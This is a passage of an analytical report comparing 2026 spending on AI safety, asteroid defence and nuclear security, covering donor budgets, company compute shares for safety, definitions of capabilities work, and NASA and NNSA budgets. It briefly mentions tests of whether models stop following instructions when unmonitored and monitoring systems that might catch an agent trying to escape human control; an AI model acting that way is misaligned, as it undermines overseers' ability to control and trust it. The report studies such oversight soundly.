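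By late November 2026, Congress had not decided on the $28 million request, most of which is for 2027. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a bill can authorise funding, but the centre gets the money only if Congress also appropriates it. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and negotiations over the full-year budget were continuing.

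The British institute and the American centre together have about $92 million for their 2026 budget years, while donors expect to commit nearly 20 times as much. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is almost as large as the British government's extra pledge to its institute, and about twice the institute's planned budget for the year. The recent growth in AI safety funding has come almost entirely from private donors, though governments also contribute in ways that spending doesn't measure, since they can pass laws and get access to models that a charity could not.

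The government figures here are minimums because they cover only Britain and the United States. They exclude the European Union's AI Office and public research programmes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and China, whose budgets should be treated as unknown, not as zero.

### Growth since 2017

Tallies of the field put spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by students linked to Stanford University. The project became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. By 2023 the funder was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, according to a post quoted by Longterm Wiki. (It also gave $46 million to technical research alone in 2024, which is a different measure.) Tallies for the whole field had reached the low hundreds of millions by 2024. Ord's 2020 figure of tens of millions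 of dollars fits this history. The increase from $9 million in 2017 to $1.9 billion in 2026 is roughly 200-fold, or about 80% a year. It exaggerates the growth in actual work, because recipients will spend much of the 2026 money later.

### Totals by source and year

In the table, "reported" means the organisation has published a figure for money it committed or budgeted, and "pledged" means it has promised or planned the money. "Estimated" covers projections, including a funder's own, and totals that include projections. A dash means no separate figure is available. Amounts are in millions of US dollars, and British and American budget years appear under the calendar year that contains most of their months.

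| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 (reported) | 351 (reported) | over 1,000 (estimated) |
| Longview Philanthropy | about 30 or less (estimated) | over 60 (reported) | 350 (estimated) |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 (estimated) | 250 (estimated) |
| Macroscopic | – | 30 (estimated) | 100 (pledged) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 35 (reported) | 20–40 (pledged) |
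| Schmidt Sciences | – | 10 (reported) | 20 (estimated) |
| Smaller funds | – | 19 (estimated) | 30 (estimated) |
| **All donors** | – | about 505 (estimated) | about 1,780 (estimated) |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | 93 (reported) | 81 (pledged) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | – | 11 (reported) |
| **Donors and these two governments** | low hundreds (estimated) | about 600 (estimated) | about 1,870 (estimated) |
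| Extra British pledges of October 2026, not in the totals | – | – | 215 over an unstated period (pledged) |

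## Budget records: AI investment, and what counts as safety

Donors and the British and American safety bodies expect to commit about $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026. In the same year, nine cloud computing companies will spend about 500 times as much on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. But some of the companies' spending has little to do with making AI more capable, and the $1.9 billion excludes AI companies' own spending on safety.

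### How much goes into AI

The market research firm TrendForce expects combined capital spending by Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to reach $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is 106% more than in 2025, which implies the companies spent about $465 billion that year. TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, having raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%.

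AI is the main reason for the increase, but the total also includes Amazon's warehouses and the ordinary websites and databases that all nine companies run for customers. If only the growth since 2025 were for AI, AI investment would still be about $490 billion. The total also omits some AI investment, such as researchers' salaries and data centres that other companies build.

Even most of the AI spending goes to things other than the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power ("compute") at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving its users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller models and other companies' AI products. If the leading developers' share grows, as Epoch AI expects, AI spending figures will need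 less correction for these other uses.

The leading developers also use much of their compute to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how an AI company should divide its compute between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Gan assumes that capability research takes half. From Anthropic's 2026 accounts, he estimates that paying customers account for at most 27–38% of the company's compute spending, so capability research may take more than half at Anthropic. But the remainder also includes internal uses other than research, and a company with many free users might divide its compute quite differently.

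Private funding of AI companies is another measure of AI investment. Like philanthropy, it comes from outsiders, but it leaves out AI spending by Google and Meta, which they can pay for from advertising profits. It also overlaps with capital spending. If investors give an AI company $10 billion and the company spends it renting a new data centre, the funding total includes the $10 billion and a cloud company's capital spending includes the cost of building the data centre. Adding the two would overstate how much new AI capacity the money bought.

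The table compares the $1.9 billion of outside safety funding with three measures of AI investment in 2026. The second row assumes that the leading developers account for half of the capital spending, and the third assumes that half of the developers' share goes to research. Both rows are rough because they apply shares of existing compute to spending on new equipment.

| What counts as AI investment | Amount | Safety funding as a share | AI investment per dollar of safety funding |
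|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by the nine companies | $957 billion | 0.20% | about $510 |
| The part for leading AI developers | about $480 billion | 0.39% | about $260 |
| The part for those developers' research | about $240 billion | 0.78% | about $130 |

Safety funding from outside the companies is below 1% in every row, although the ratio varies fourfold depending on the denominator. That variation is a good reason to distrust any precise figure.

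Both sides of the ratio also overstate a single year's activity, because recipients spend multi-year grants gradually and cloud companies use data centres for many years after building them. If recipients spend half of each Coefficient Giving grant in the following year, the ratio in the first row falls from 0.20% to about 0.16%. Spreading the cost of data centres over their useful lives would raise it again.

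The ratio of outside safety funding to the nine companies' capital spending has risen recently. In 2025, safety funding was about $600 million, or 0.13% of capital spending. It then roughly tripled while capital spending doubled. If TrendForce's 2027 forecast is right, safety funding would have to reach about $3 billion that year to keep the ratio from falling. Safety funding has grown more slowly than Anthropic's compute spending, which Gan reports doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, a fourfold increase in a year.

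### Safety work inside AI companies

AI companies employ safety researchers and give them compute, but outsiders can rarely see how much. Anthropic published one of the few direct measurements in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposed that companies track how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

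Anthropic examined its compute use from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety took about 6% of research compute that week, a figure that excludes compute for customers. If research takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute, safety's share of the total is about 4%.

A single week is a small sample. If Anthropic had run twice as much capability research that week and the same amount of safety research, the safety share would have been about 3%. The company also decided for itself which projects were safety research. It plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor these measures, which would help with both problems if they publish findings that cover a longer period.

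Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so a share of compute doesn't measure the whole effort. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each, and 200 of them work on safety. It also spends $10 billion on research compute, 6% of it for safety. Safety then gets 20% of the staff, 6% of the compute and about 7% of the combined spending. All three figures are correct, but a company that wanted to look careful would quote its share of staff.

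More compute for safety may also bring only modest gains. In Gan's main scenario, half of what a company learns about safety comes from staff studying models already in use, which requires no dedicated compute. The other half depends on compute but has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Those numbers are assumptions chosen to make the model work, not measurements.

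The compute still has a cost. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has usually exceeded supply, so chips that run safety experiments could otherwise earn money or train a better model. At the made-up company above, safety compute costs $600 million a year, more than all donors committed to AI safety in 2025. A company that spends 6% of its research compute budget on safety would need a budget of about $31 billion to match the outside funding expected for 2026.

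Spending inside companies could therefore be larger than all the outside funding. Applying Anthropic's 6% to the $240 billion in the table's last row would give about $14 billion. A share of 1% would give $2.4 billion, still more than donors and the two governments expect to commit. Neither figure is a usable estimate of industry spending, because one week at one company is weak evidence about its competitors. But the claim that the world spends less than $2 billion a year on AI safety is well supported only for money from outside the companies.

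### What companies publish

Publications offer a way to compare companies that don't disclose their compute. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then labelled each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

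OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, though much of its output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's share had fallen steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the trends are more informative than the ranking.

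The Anthropic result may come largely from where Finke looked. A reader pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety posts, and Finke agreed that a second version should include it. He also noted that Anthropic might have kept its safety share constant while its product teams began to publish more. The study gave a short blog post the same weight as a large team's year-long project. DeepMind's list of papers isn't really comparable with the other two companies' blogs, which feature only selected work.

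Secrecy is a more serious problem. As another reader objected, companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, while they have less reason to hide safety results. If a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the capability projects, safety makes up 10 of its 18 publications, or 56%, but only 20% of its projects. DeepMind's work in the natural sciences instead lowers the safety share of its publications, because it adds many papers unrelated to safety or to its leading language models.

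Counting safety staff would capture people who publish little and use little computing power, but someone would have to decide who works on safety. An engineer might spend one day training a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon and the next training it to stop refusing harmless chemistry questions. A company could reasonably count her as a full safety researcher, half of one, or not at all.

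### Which activities count

A charity that studies how models might deceive people is clearly working on AI safety. Most activities inside an AI company serve several purposes, and people who agree on what AI safety means can still disagree about how to classify nearly all of them.

Training a model to follow instructions is the largest of these cases. It is part of alignment because a powerful model that doesn't follow instructions is dangerous. But such a model is also useless as a product, so companies would do this training even if nobody worried about catastrophe. One sensible rule is to count only work beyond what customers would demand anyway. That would exclude most instruction training but include, for example, tests of whether a model stops following instructions when nothing in its input suggests it is being monitored. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a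 company would have done without the concern about catastrophe.

Security spending is also hard to classify. Preventing thieves from copying a powerful model keeps it away from people who would remove its safeguards, and Coefficient Giving includes security in its AI safety portfolio. But the same measures protect trade secrets worth billions of dollars. Some of a company's security budget belongs in the safety total because security is one of the more direct ways to prevent misuse, but counting all of it would overstate spending on safety.

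Misuse filters check what users ask for and what models answer. Some block help with biological weapons, which clearly belongs in a catastrophe budget. Others stop spam, fraud or embarrassing answers. Companies also monitor their own AI agents. Anthropic's real-time system checked over a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reported. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Such a system might one day catch an agent trying to escape human control, but a bank would want something like it just to stop an agent from deleting its records. The cost of filters and monitors also rises with use, so a company that doubled its sales could double its spending on them without making any model safer.

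Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. It might reveal hidden aims, but it might also show engineers why a model makes mistakes, which helps them build a more capable one. Many researchers would still count it as safety spending because there are few other ways to detect hidden aims. For a strict count, it would be better to classify projects individually, since a study of deception and a study of how to make a model run faster can use the same techniques.

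Some companies sell "AI safety" products, such as software that keeps a shop's chatbot from insulting customers. Money invested in these companies is ordinary AI investment, and most of it does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. Political spending on a campaign for stricter AI laws might reduce the risk more than the same money spent on research, but a campaign against those laws might also use the word "safety". Tallies that cover research and training can reasonably leave out both investment in these companies and political spending, as long as they aren't presented as totals for everything people spend on reducing the risk.

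"Safetywashing" means presenting ordinary product work, or research that mainly makes models more capable, as safety work. It can happen without anyone lying. If a company gains a better reputation or looser regulation by reporting a high safety share, its managers have a reason to count each doubtful case as safety. That incentive would be stronger under the proposals for a minimum share of research devoted to safety.

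People also disagree about whether work clearly intended for safety reduces risk. One reader of Finke's study argued that nothing the companies do could prevent their technology from killing everyone. In his view, the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams, because governments would be easier to persuade to shut them down. Few people who fund the field would agree, but he is right that a budget records what people are trying to do, and that a dollar can count as safety spending without reducing any risk.

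### A definition designed to withstand cheating

Researchers who want to slow AI development have had to write stricter definitions, because a company could escape a limit on capability research by renaming it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, November 2026) proposes one. Westover and Sheffield wanted limits on "capabilities activities" to substantially slow AI progress even if companies adjusted or relabelled their work. They also wanted reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

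The simplest definition that meets those conditions counts everything an AI company does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield rejected it because they thought companies should be free to use their remaining compute for safety, and that letting the public use AI spreads power and knowledge about what models can do. They allowed exceptions for narrowly defined safety work and product development, but would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than exempt capabilities research. If the exceptions proved too hard to police, they would consider dropping them.

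In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, released the same day, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a way for a company to apply such a boundary. The company would log each job on its chips, including who ran it and what code and data it used. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the research jobs, placing any that improved capabilities in the capabilities category, even if they also improved safety. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, and an outside auditor would check them.

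Their made-up disclosure gives 64% of compute to capability research, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer conversations that the company later uses for training, and 4% to filters that check for misuse. The remaining 7% is idle. The next table applies these shares to an imaginary company that uses $10 billion of compute a year. The last row assumes that a tenth of the capability research also has a serious safety purpose.

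| What counts as safety | Share of compute | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research with little or no effect on capabilities | 4% | $400 million |
| The same, plus misuse filters | 8% | $800 million |
| The same, plus a tenth of capability research | 14.4% | $1.44 billion |

The broad total is more than three times the narrow one, although the company's work is the same in both cases. At 4%, its safety compute costs less than donors committed to AI safety worldwide in 2025, while at 14.4% it costs nearly three times that amount. Even the narrow figure may be slightly too high, because research that doesn't improve capabilities can include product development unrelated to safety.

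Westover and Sheffield's definition was made for slowing AI down, so it isn't ideal for comparing budgets. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which makes sense when the aim is to limit the use of chips. In a safety budget, this could leave out much of what matters, since Anthropic's caveat was that safety research tends to need less compute. They also prefer to overcount capabilities, so the narrow figure is better read as a minimum for safety research than as a best estimate.

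Auditing would reduce the uncertainty, though probably not enough to confirm small differences. Dean and Larsen think companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. An audit could then show that a company had moved much of its compute away from capability research, but not whether its safety share had risen from 4% to 6%.

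### How strictly other budgets count

Spending on asteroid risk is the easiest to count, because NASA's planetary defence budget has a clear purpose and little of it would make commercial sense without the threat of an impact. A strict count leaves out observatories that find asteroids while studying the rest of the sky, which would exist anyway.

Pandemic budgets are usually much broader. Laboratories that monitor seasonal flu and factories that make vaccines would help in a global catastrophe, but governments pay for them mainly to deal with more ordinary diseases. Including such work can greatly change a comparison, as Reason's criticism of Posner's bioterrorism figure showed. A count as strict as Dean and Larsen's would include only spending aimed at the worst outbreaks, such as defences against engineered pathogens, and leave out much of what governments call preparedness.

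Governments that own nuclear weapons say the weapons prevent war by deterring attacks. If that counted as risk reduction, military budgets would far exceed everything else in the comparison. Most people who compare catastrophe budgets count only efforts such as securing nuclear material and supporting arms control. They exclude deterrence, even though its stated purpose is to prevent the catastrophe, because they doubt that it works or because it creates part of the danger. The same reasoning would exclude spending by an AI company that said it was building powerful AI so that a careful developer builds it first.

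The fairest comparison would give each danger a narrow total, for work done mainly to prevent a catastrophe, and a broad total that adds other work likely to help. The $1.9 billion for AI is close to a narrow total, although it includes some donor money for related causes and excludes the companies' own research. Comparing it with a pandemic budget that includes flu monitoring and vaccine factories would make AI risk look neglected even if governments and companies treated the two dangers the same way.

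## Budget records: asteroid defence

NASA's planetary defence budget has grown from about $4 million a year in the early 2000s to roughly $340 million in 2026. Most of the current money is for a single space telescope, and NASA expects the budget to fall by about three-quarters once the telescope is built.

### Two surveys and a missed deadline

In 1994, Congress told NASA to plan a survey that would find at least 90% of nearby asteroids and comets about a kilometre across within ten years, according to a letter to a U.S. Senate appropriations subcommittee (2025). An object of that size could cause civilisation to collapse, so the survey dealt with the worst danger first. Large asteroids are also relatively bright and few, and astronomers had found most of them by the early 2010s.

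In 2005, Congress set a much harder target: finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could destroy a city, but such asteroids are fainter and much more numerous than kilometre-wide ones. Chevalier describes the project as largely unfunded at first. When NASA's inspector general examined the programme in 2014, one official was managing a loose collection of research projects, and astronomers had found 24% of the objects. By April 2025 they had found about 45%, according to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace, about two percentage points a year, they would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

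Undiscovered asteroids can arrive without warning. In July 2019, astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres across on the same day that it passed between the Earth and the Moon. In 2020, they noticed another of similar size only after it had gone by.

NASA's NEO Surveyor is a space telescope that will detect the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily in visible light. It will also spot objects approaching from the direction of the Sun, which telescopes on the ground mostly can't see. NASA wants it to find two-thirds of the hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years and help reach the 90% target set in 2005 within 10 to 12 years. If it launches by the June 2028 deadline, NASA will meet that target around 2040, two decades late.

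NASA had to rework its plans for the telescope, which delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Tight budgets caused part of the delay. NASA was still building the spacecraft in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

### Testing a deflection

Finding a dangerous asteroid is useful mainly if someone can do something about it. In September 2022, NASA's DART mission carried out the first test of a way to deflect an asteroid. It deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, which posed no threat to Earth but is large enough to destroy a city, and changed its orbit around a larger asteroid. NASA has not tested the alternatives, which include nuclear explosions and using a spacecraft's gravity to pull an asteroid slowly off course. DART is therefore much better evidence about deflecting city-destroying asteroids than about deflecting the kilometre-wide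 ones that threaten civilisation.

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a follow-up mission, Hera, which cost about $398 million and reached the two asteroids in November 2026. ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* reports that the crash turned an entire side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater. Debris flying off an asteroid adds to the push from a collision, so engineers need to know how asteroids break up to predict how far a spacecraft would move another one.

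Chevalier estimates that NASA and ESA account for the vast majority of the world's spending on asteroid risk. Her generous estimate of European spending is $193 million a year, about half as much per person as in the United States. The actual figure may be far lower. If ESA had spread Hera's cost over six years, it would have spent about $66 million a year, or 15 cents per resident of the European Union, compared with nearly 90 cents per American. Japan is also preparing an asteroid mission, but most countries spend almost nothing and would still benefit if NASA deflected an asteroid heading for them.

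### The budget in 2026 and after

The next table gives NASA's planetary defence budget in millions of dollars. The 2024 figures, the 2026 request and the projections come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The amount Congress approved for the telescope in 2026 comes from Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026), and the House committee's 2027 figure comes from Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026).

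| Fiscal year | Telescope | Other work | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 255.7 | 41.0 | 296.7 | Final plan |
| 2026 | 266.3 | 38.0 | 304.2 | White House request |
| 2026 | 300.0 | – | about 340 | Approved by Congress (total estimated) |
| 2027 | 305.5 | 40.8 | 346.3 | Projection |
| 2027 | 283.7 | – | about 325 | House committee bill (total estimated) |
| 2028 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 81.0 | Projection |
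| 2029 | 33.1 | 51.0 | 84.1 | Projection |
| 2030 | 33.0 | 41.0 | 74.0 | Projection |

The two estimated totals assume other work gets about $40 million, as in most years. The full 2026 figure is uncertain because NASA had not published its spending plan by late April, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The White House asked for a 46% cut to NASA's science programmes but kept funding for the telescope (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The House committee would cut science less deeply, and a Senate subcommittee proposed a small increase in November. Meanwhile, the government-wide stopgap law keeps NASA as a whole at its 2026 level (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

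Spending is projected to fall in 2028 because a telescope costs much more to build than to operate. But NASA's other asteroid work may need more money at the same time. NEO Surveyor and a new observatory in Chile will together produce about ten times as much asteroid data as all current sources combined, and astronomers will have to observe many of the newly discovered objects again to work out their orbits. The inspector general found that two existing observatories had put off maintenance, and that one needed to replace two old cameras. NASA's planetary defence office had only one full-time government employee in May 2025, with help from a contractor.

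Because the telescope dominates the budget, a single year is a poor guide to long-run spending. The average from 2024 to 2030 is around $215 million a year, based on the estimates and projections above and about $300 million for 2025.

In 2024, NASA's planetary defence budget was $297 million, while Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety. Donors and the British and American safety bodies expect to commit more than five times NASA's planetary defence budget to AI safety in 2026, so older claims that the world spends more on asteroids are out of date. The US government, however, still spends about 30 times as much on asteroids as on its main AI safety body.

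### What asteroid 2024 YR4 changed

In late December 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated it was 40 to 90 metres across, so an impact could have devastated a city but would not have been a global catastrophe. Estimates of the chance of impact usually drop to zero within days as astronomers refine an asteroid's orbit, but this one rose above 1% in January and reached 3.1% on 18 February, before new observations almost ruled out a collision.

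The 1% threshold required NASA to alert other government agencies and an international network of astronomers. This was the first use of the formal procedure, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Near the peak of public interest, Jared Isaacman, who later became head of NASA, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded" for the risk. At a House hearing in May, Representative George Whitesides asked whether NASA should spend more.

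The asteroid got a lot of attention, but there is little sign that this led to much extra funding. For 2026, the White House requested 2.5% more for planetary defence than was budgeted in 2024, while proposing to cut NASA's science budget by almost half. Congress then gave the telescope 13% more than the White House had requested, but less than the $320 million requested in the letter to the Senate subcommittee.

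The telescope's construction schedule explains this at least as well as the scare does. In its 2027 request, the White House also protected two other science missions close to launch, a probe to Saturn's moon Titan and a general-purpose space telescope, neither of which has much to do with asteroid defence. Congress reversed most of the proposed 2026 cuts across NASA science, too. If the scare had changed the government's priorities, the change would most likely appear in the budget for finding and tracking asteroids from the ground, but the White House proposed cutting the part of the budget that includes this work from $41 million to $38 million.

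NASA lacked the money to send a new mission to Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres across, before it passes within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. The White House wanted to cancel plans for an existing spacecraft to visit Apophis after the flyby, but Congress provided $20 million to keep the mission going.

### What the spending implies about the value of a life

Chevalier used asteroid spending to test an economic model by Jones, which suggests that society should spend a large share of its income on reducing AI risk. Her method is revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they actually spend. If Americans really valued protection from extinction as highly as official figures suggest, their spending on asteroids should reflect it. The calculation has five steps:

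1. NASA spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. Chevalier rounds the total up to $3 billion.
2. Without any defence, the yearly chance of an asteroid devastating the United States is 1/700,000 for a global impact plus 0.02 × 1/20,000 for a local one, or about 2.4 in a million.
3. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved the risk. The reduction is 1.2 in a million a year, or 1.2 in 100,000 over the ten-year period that Jones uses.
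4. With a population of 340 million, that reduction saves about 4,080 American lives in expectation.
5. Dividing $3 billion by 4,080 gives about $735,000 per life, which Chevalier rounds to $0.75 million.

Jones uses a benchmark of $7.5 million per life for this exercise, ten times as much, and the US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million. Chevalier concludes that actual spending on asteroids is probably low by these standards, and that a model based on the official value of a life may greatly overestimate what a government will spend to prevent extinction.

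Public opposition can't explain the low spending. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60% of American adults said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. (Chevalier describes the 60% as wanting it to be NASA's highest priority, which is a stronger claim.) Only 12% said that sending people to the Moon should be a top priority, yet NASA's budget for human exploration of the Moon and Mars is more than 20 times its planetary defence budget. However, Pew's result doesn't measure how much tax people would pay for asteroid monitoring.

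### How well the calculation holds up

The $0.75 million figure depends on several assumptions that could easily be wrong. The table shows how the figure changes under different assumptions, with the cost held at $3 billion.

| Assumption | Expected American lives saved | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's original | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
| No city-sized strikes | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
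| Risk fell by 10% instead of 50% | 820 | $3.7 million |
| No city-sized strikes, and earlier surveys had already removed 90% of the remaining risk | 240 | $12 million |
| Same as the previous row, but benefits last 50 years | 1,210 | $2.5 million |

The second row leaves out asteroids that could destroy an American city. Chevalier clearly overstates their toll by counting each one as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Most wouldn't hit a city, so leaving them out is closer to the truth than counting them in full. The implied value rises to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark.

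The assumption that NASA halved the risk matters more. Chevalier calls it a back-of-the-envelope guess, and if NASA had cut the risk by only about 5%, the implied value would rise to $7.5 million. There are good reasons to think 50% is too high for the largest asteroids. The 1 in 700,000 chance describes how often they hit the Earth over very long periods, but astronomers had already found most of them before 2015 and could check whether any were on course to hit. DART tested a deflection on a much smaller asteroid, and much of the recent money has gone to a telescope that hasn't launched.

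If, as in the fourth row, earlier surveys had removed 90% of the risk from the largest asteroids and the $3 billion halved what was left, the implied value would be about $12 million. That is roughly the official figure, so the apparent underspending would disappear.

Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can often predict its path for about a century, so a survey's benefits last much longer than ten years. Counting 50 years of benefits, without discounting later ones, reduces the $12 million to $2.5 million. Including people in other countries would reduce the figure much further, because a civilisation-threatening impact would endanger all 8 billion people.

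The inference also has the weakness that Parson found in Posner's method, since a low total may only mean that protection is cheap. Chevalier deals with this by assuming that each extra dollar of asteroid spending buys as much safety as the last. Refusing to spend another $3 billion suggests a low value if that sum would have removed the rest of the risk, but if further spending would have achieved much less, the country may have stopped at a sensible point. Chevalier acknowledges that less favourable returns would raise the implied value.

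Her conclusion that the United States spends too little on asteroid defence is still plausible, especially since Congress underfunded its own 2005 target for so long. The tenfold gap is much less certain, and it would be a mistake to use $0.75 million as a measure of what Americans will pay to avoid extinction.

### Asteroids as a benchmark for AI

Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because several of the usual excuses for low spending don't apply to it. Scientists can measure the risk, the public supports the work, and a deflection has succeeded. Because the benefits are global, countries can leave the cost to others, much as they can with AI. If governments took decades to fund work with such a clear case, advocates of large AI safety budgets shouldn't expect a good economic argument to be enough.

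But AI differs in ways that make the comparison unreliable as a forecast. Experts disagree so widely about the risk from AI that voters can't easily tell whether a government is spending enough on AI safety. AI safety also has no equivalent of DART, so it's harder to say what a given sum would buy.

American spending on asteroid defence doesn't lead other countries to take more risks, but Chevalier warns that American limits on AI development might, especially in countries that most need AI's economic benefits. Such limits could also cost far more in lost income than in government spending, and a budget comparison would leave out that lost income.

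AI safety has some funding advantages over asteroid defence. Companies can't sell powerful AI for long if customers can't control it, whereas hardly anyone can make money by protecting the Earth from asteroids. AI safety has also attracted far more money from private donors.

Delay is also much less dangerous for asteroid defence than for work on AI risk. The chance of a civilisation-threatening impact during the 20 years between NASA's missed deadline and the likely completion of its survey is about 1 in 35,000, and lower still after excluding the large asteroids that astronomers have already ruled out. Even on the superforecasters' low estimates from 2022, the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2050 was about ten times as high.

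## Budget records: nuclear security

Nuclear budgets are much harder to compare than asteroid budgets because they cover three very different kinds of spending. The nine nuclear-armed countries spent $118.8 billion on their weapons in 2025, according to *Premeditated* (2026), an annual tally by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Government programmes to prevent nuclear theft and the spread of weapons cost roughly $3 billion a year, and private foundations give $50 million or less. Nuclear war can look like the best-funded danger or one of the most neglected, depending on which spending is counted.

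### The weapons themselves

The United States spent $69.2 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, more than the other eight nuclear-armed countries combined. China came second with $13.5 billion, followed by Britain with $12.6 billion and Russia with $9.5 billion. The worldwide total rose 19% in a year, and the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the increase.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. For Britain, ICAN started with the published defence nuclear budget and subtracted the cost of submarines that don't carry nuclear weapons. For the United States, it added $20 billion that Congress provided for warheads to $49.2 billion that the Pentagon requested for missiles, submarines and bombers. The $49.2 billion is a request rather than actual spending, and it includes the new B-21 bomber, which will also carry conventional bombs.

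China publishes no reliable figure, so ICAN assumed that China spends 4% of its military budget on nuclear weapons, based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. If the true share were 8%, the world total would rise by 11%. For North Korea, ICAN combined recent national income with a 2009 estimate of the share spent on the military and a 2011 estimate of the share of military spending that goes to the nuclear programme. The world total is still probably about right, because three-quarters of it comes from the United States, Britain and France, which publish far more about their budgets.

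### Preventing theft and the spread of weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, makes and maintains American warheads. It has a separate account for nonproliferation, which means keeping nuclear weapons and the materials for them away from other countries and terrorists. Congress gave that account $2.37 billion for fiscal 2026, down from the $2.58 billion for 2024 reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

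The next table shows the account's main programmes in millions of dollars, with the warhead account for comparison. The figures come from NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Programme | 2026, approved | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weapons-usable material from civilian use | 328 | 266 | −19% |
| Securing nuclear and radioactive material, and detecting smuggling | 525 | 391 | −26% |
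| Arms control, export controls and support for inspections | 212 | 214 | +1% |
| Research on detecting weapons programmes and explosions | 809 | 819 | +1% |
| Counterterrorism and emergency response | 531 | 686 | +29% |
| **Whole nonproliferation account, with smaller items** | **2,367** | **2,390** | **+1%** |
| Warheads (separate account) | 20,378 | 27,441 | +35% |

The request keeps the total almost level but moves money from securing material to responding to emergencies. NNSA says it can cut the budget for securing material because it is still using extra money that Congress provided in 2026. The extra money would explain a one-year dip, but the agency seems to be planning a lasting cut, because it projects only $398 million for the programme in 2028 and $423 million in 2031.

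A House committee approved less for 2027, $2.08 billion, partly to make other countries less dependent on American help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee had not produced its own version by mid-July.

Much of this work would do little to prevent a nuclear war. The emergency teams helped protect the 2026 football World Cup. The programme for securing material is replacing hospital machines that irradiate blood with radioactive caesium, which a terrorist could use to contaminate part of a city. These are sensible precautions, but a strict count of spending on global catastrophes would leave most of them out. The $212 million for arms control and inspections is more clearly connected to war between countries.

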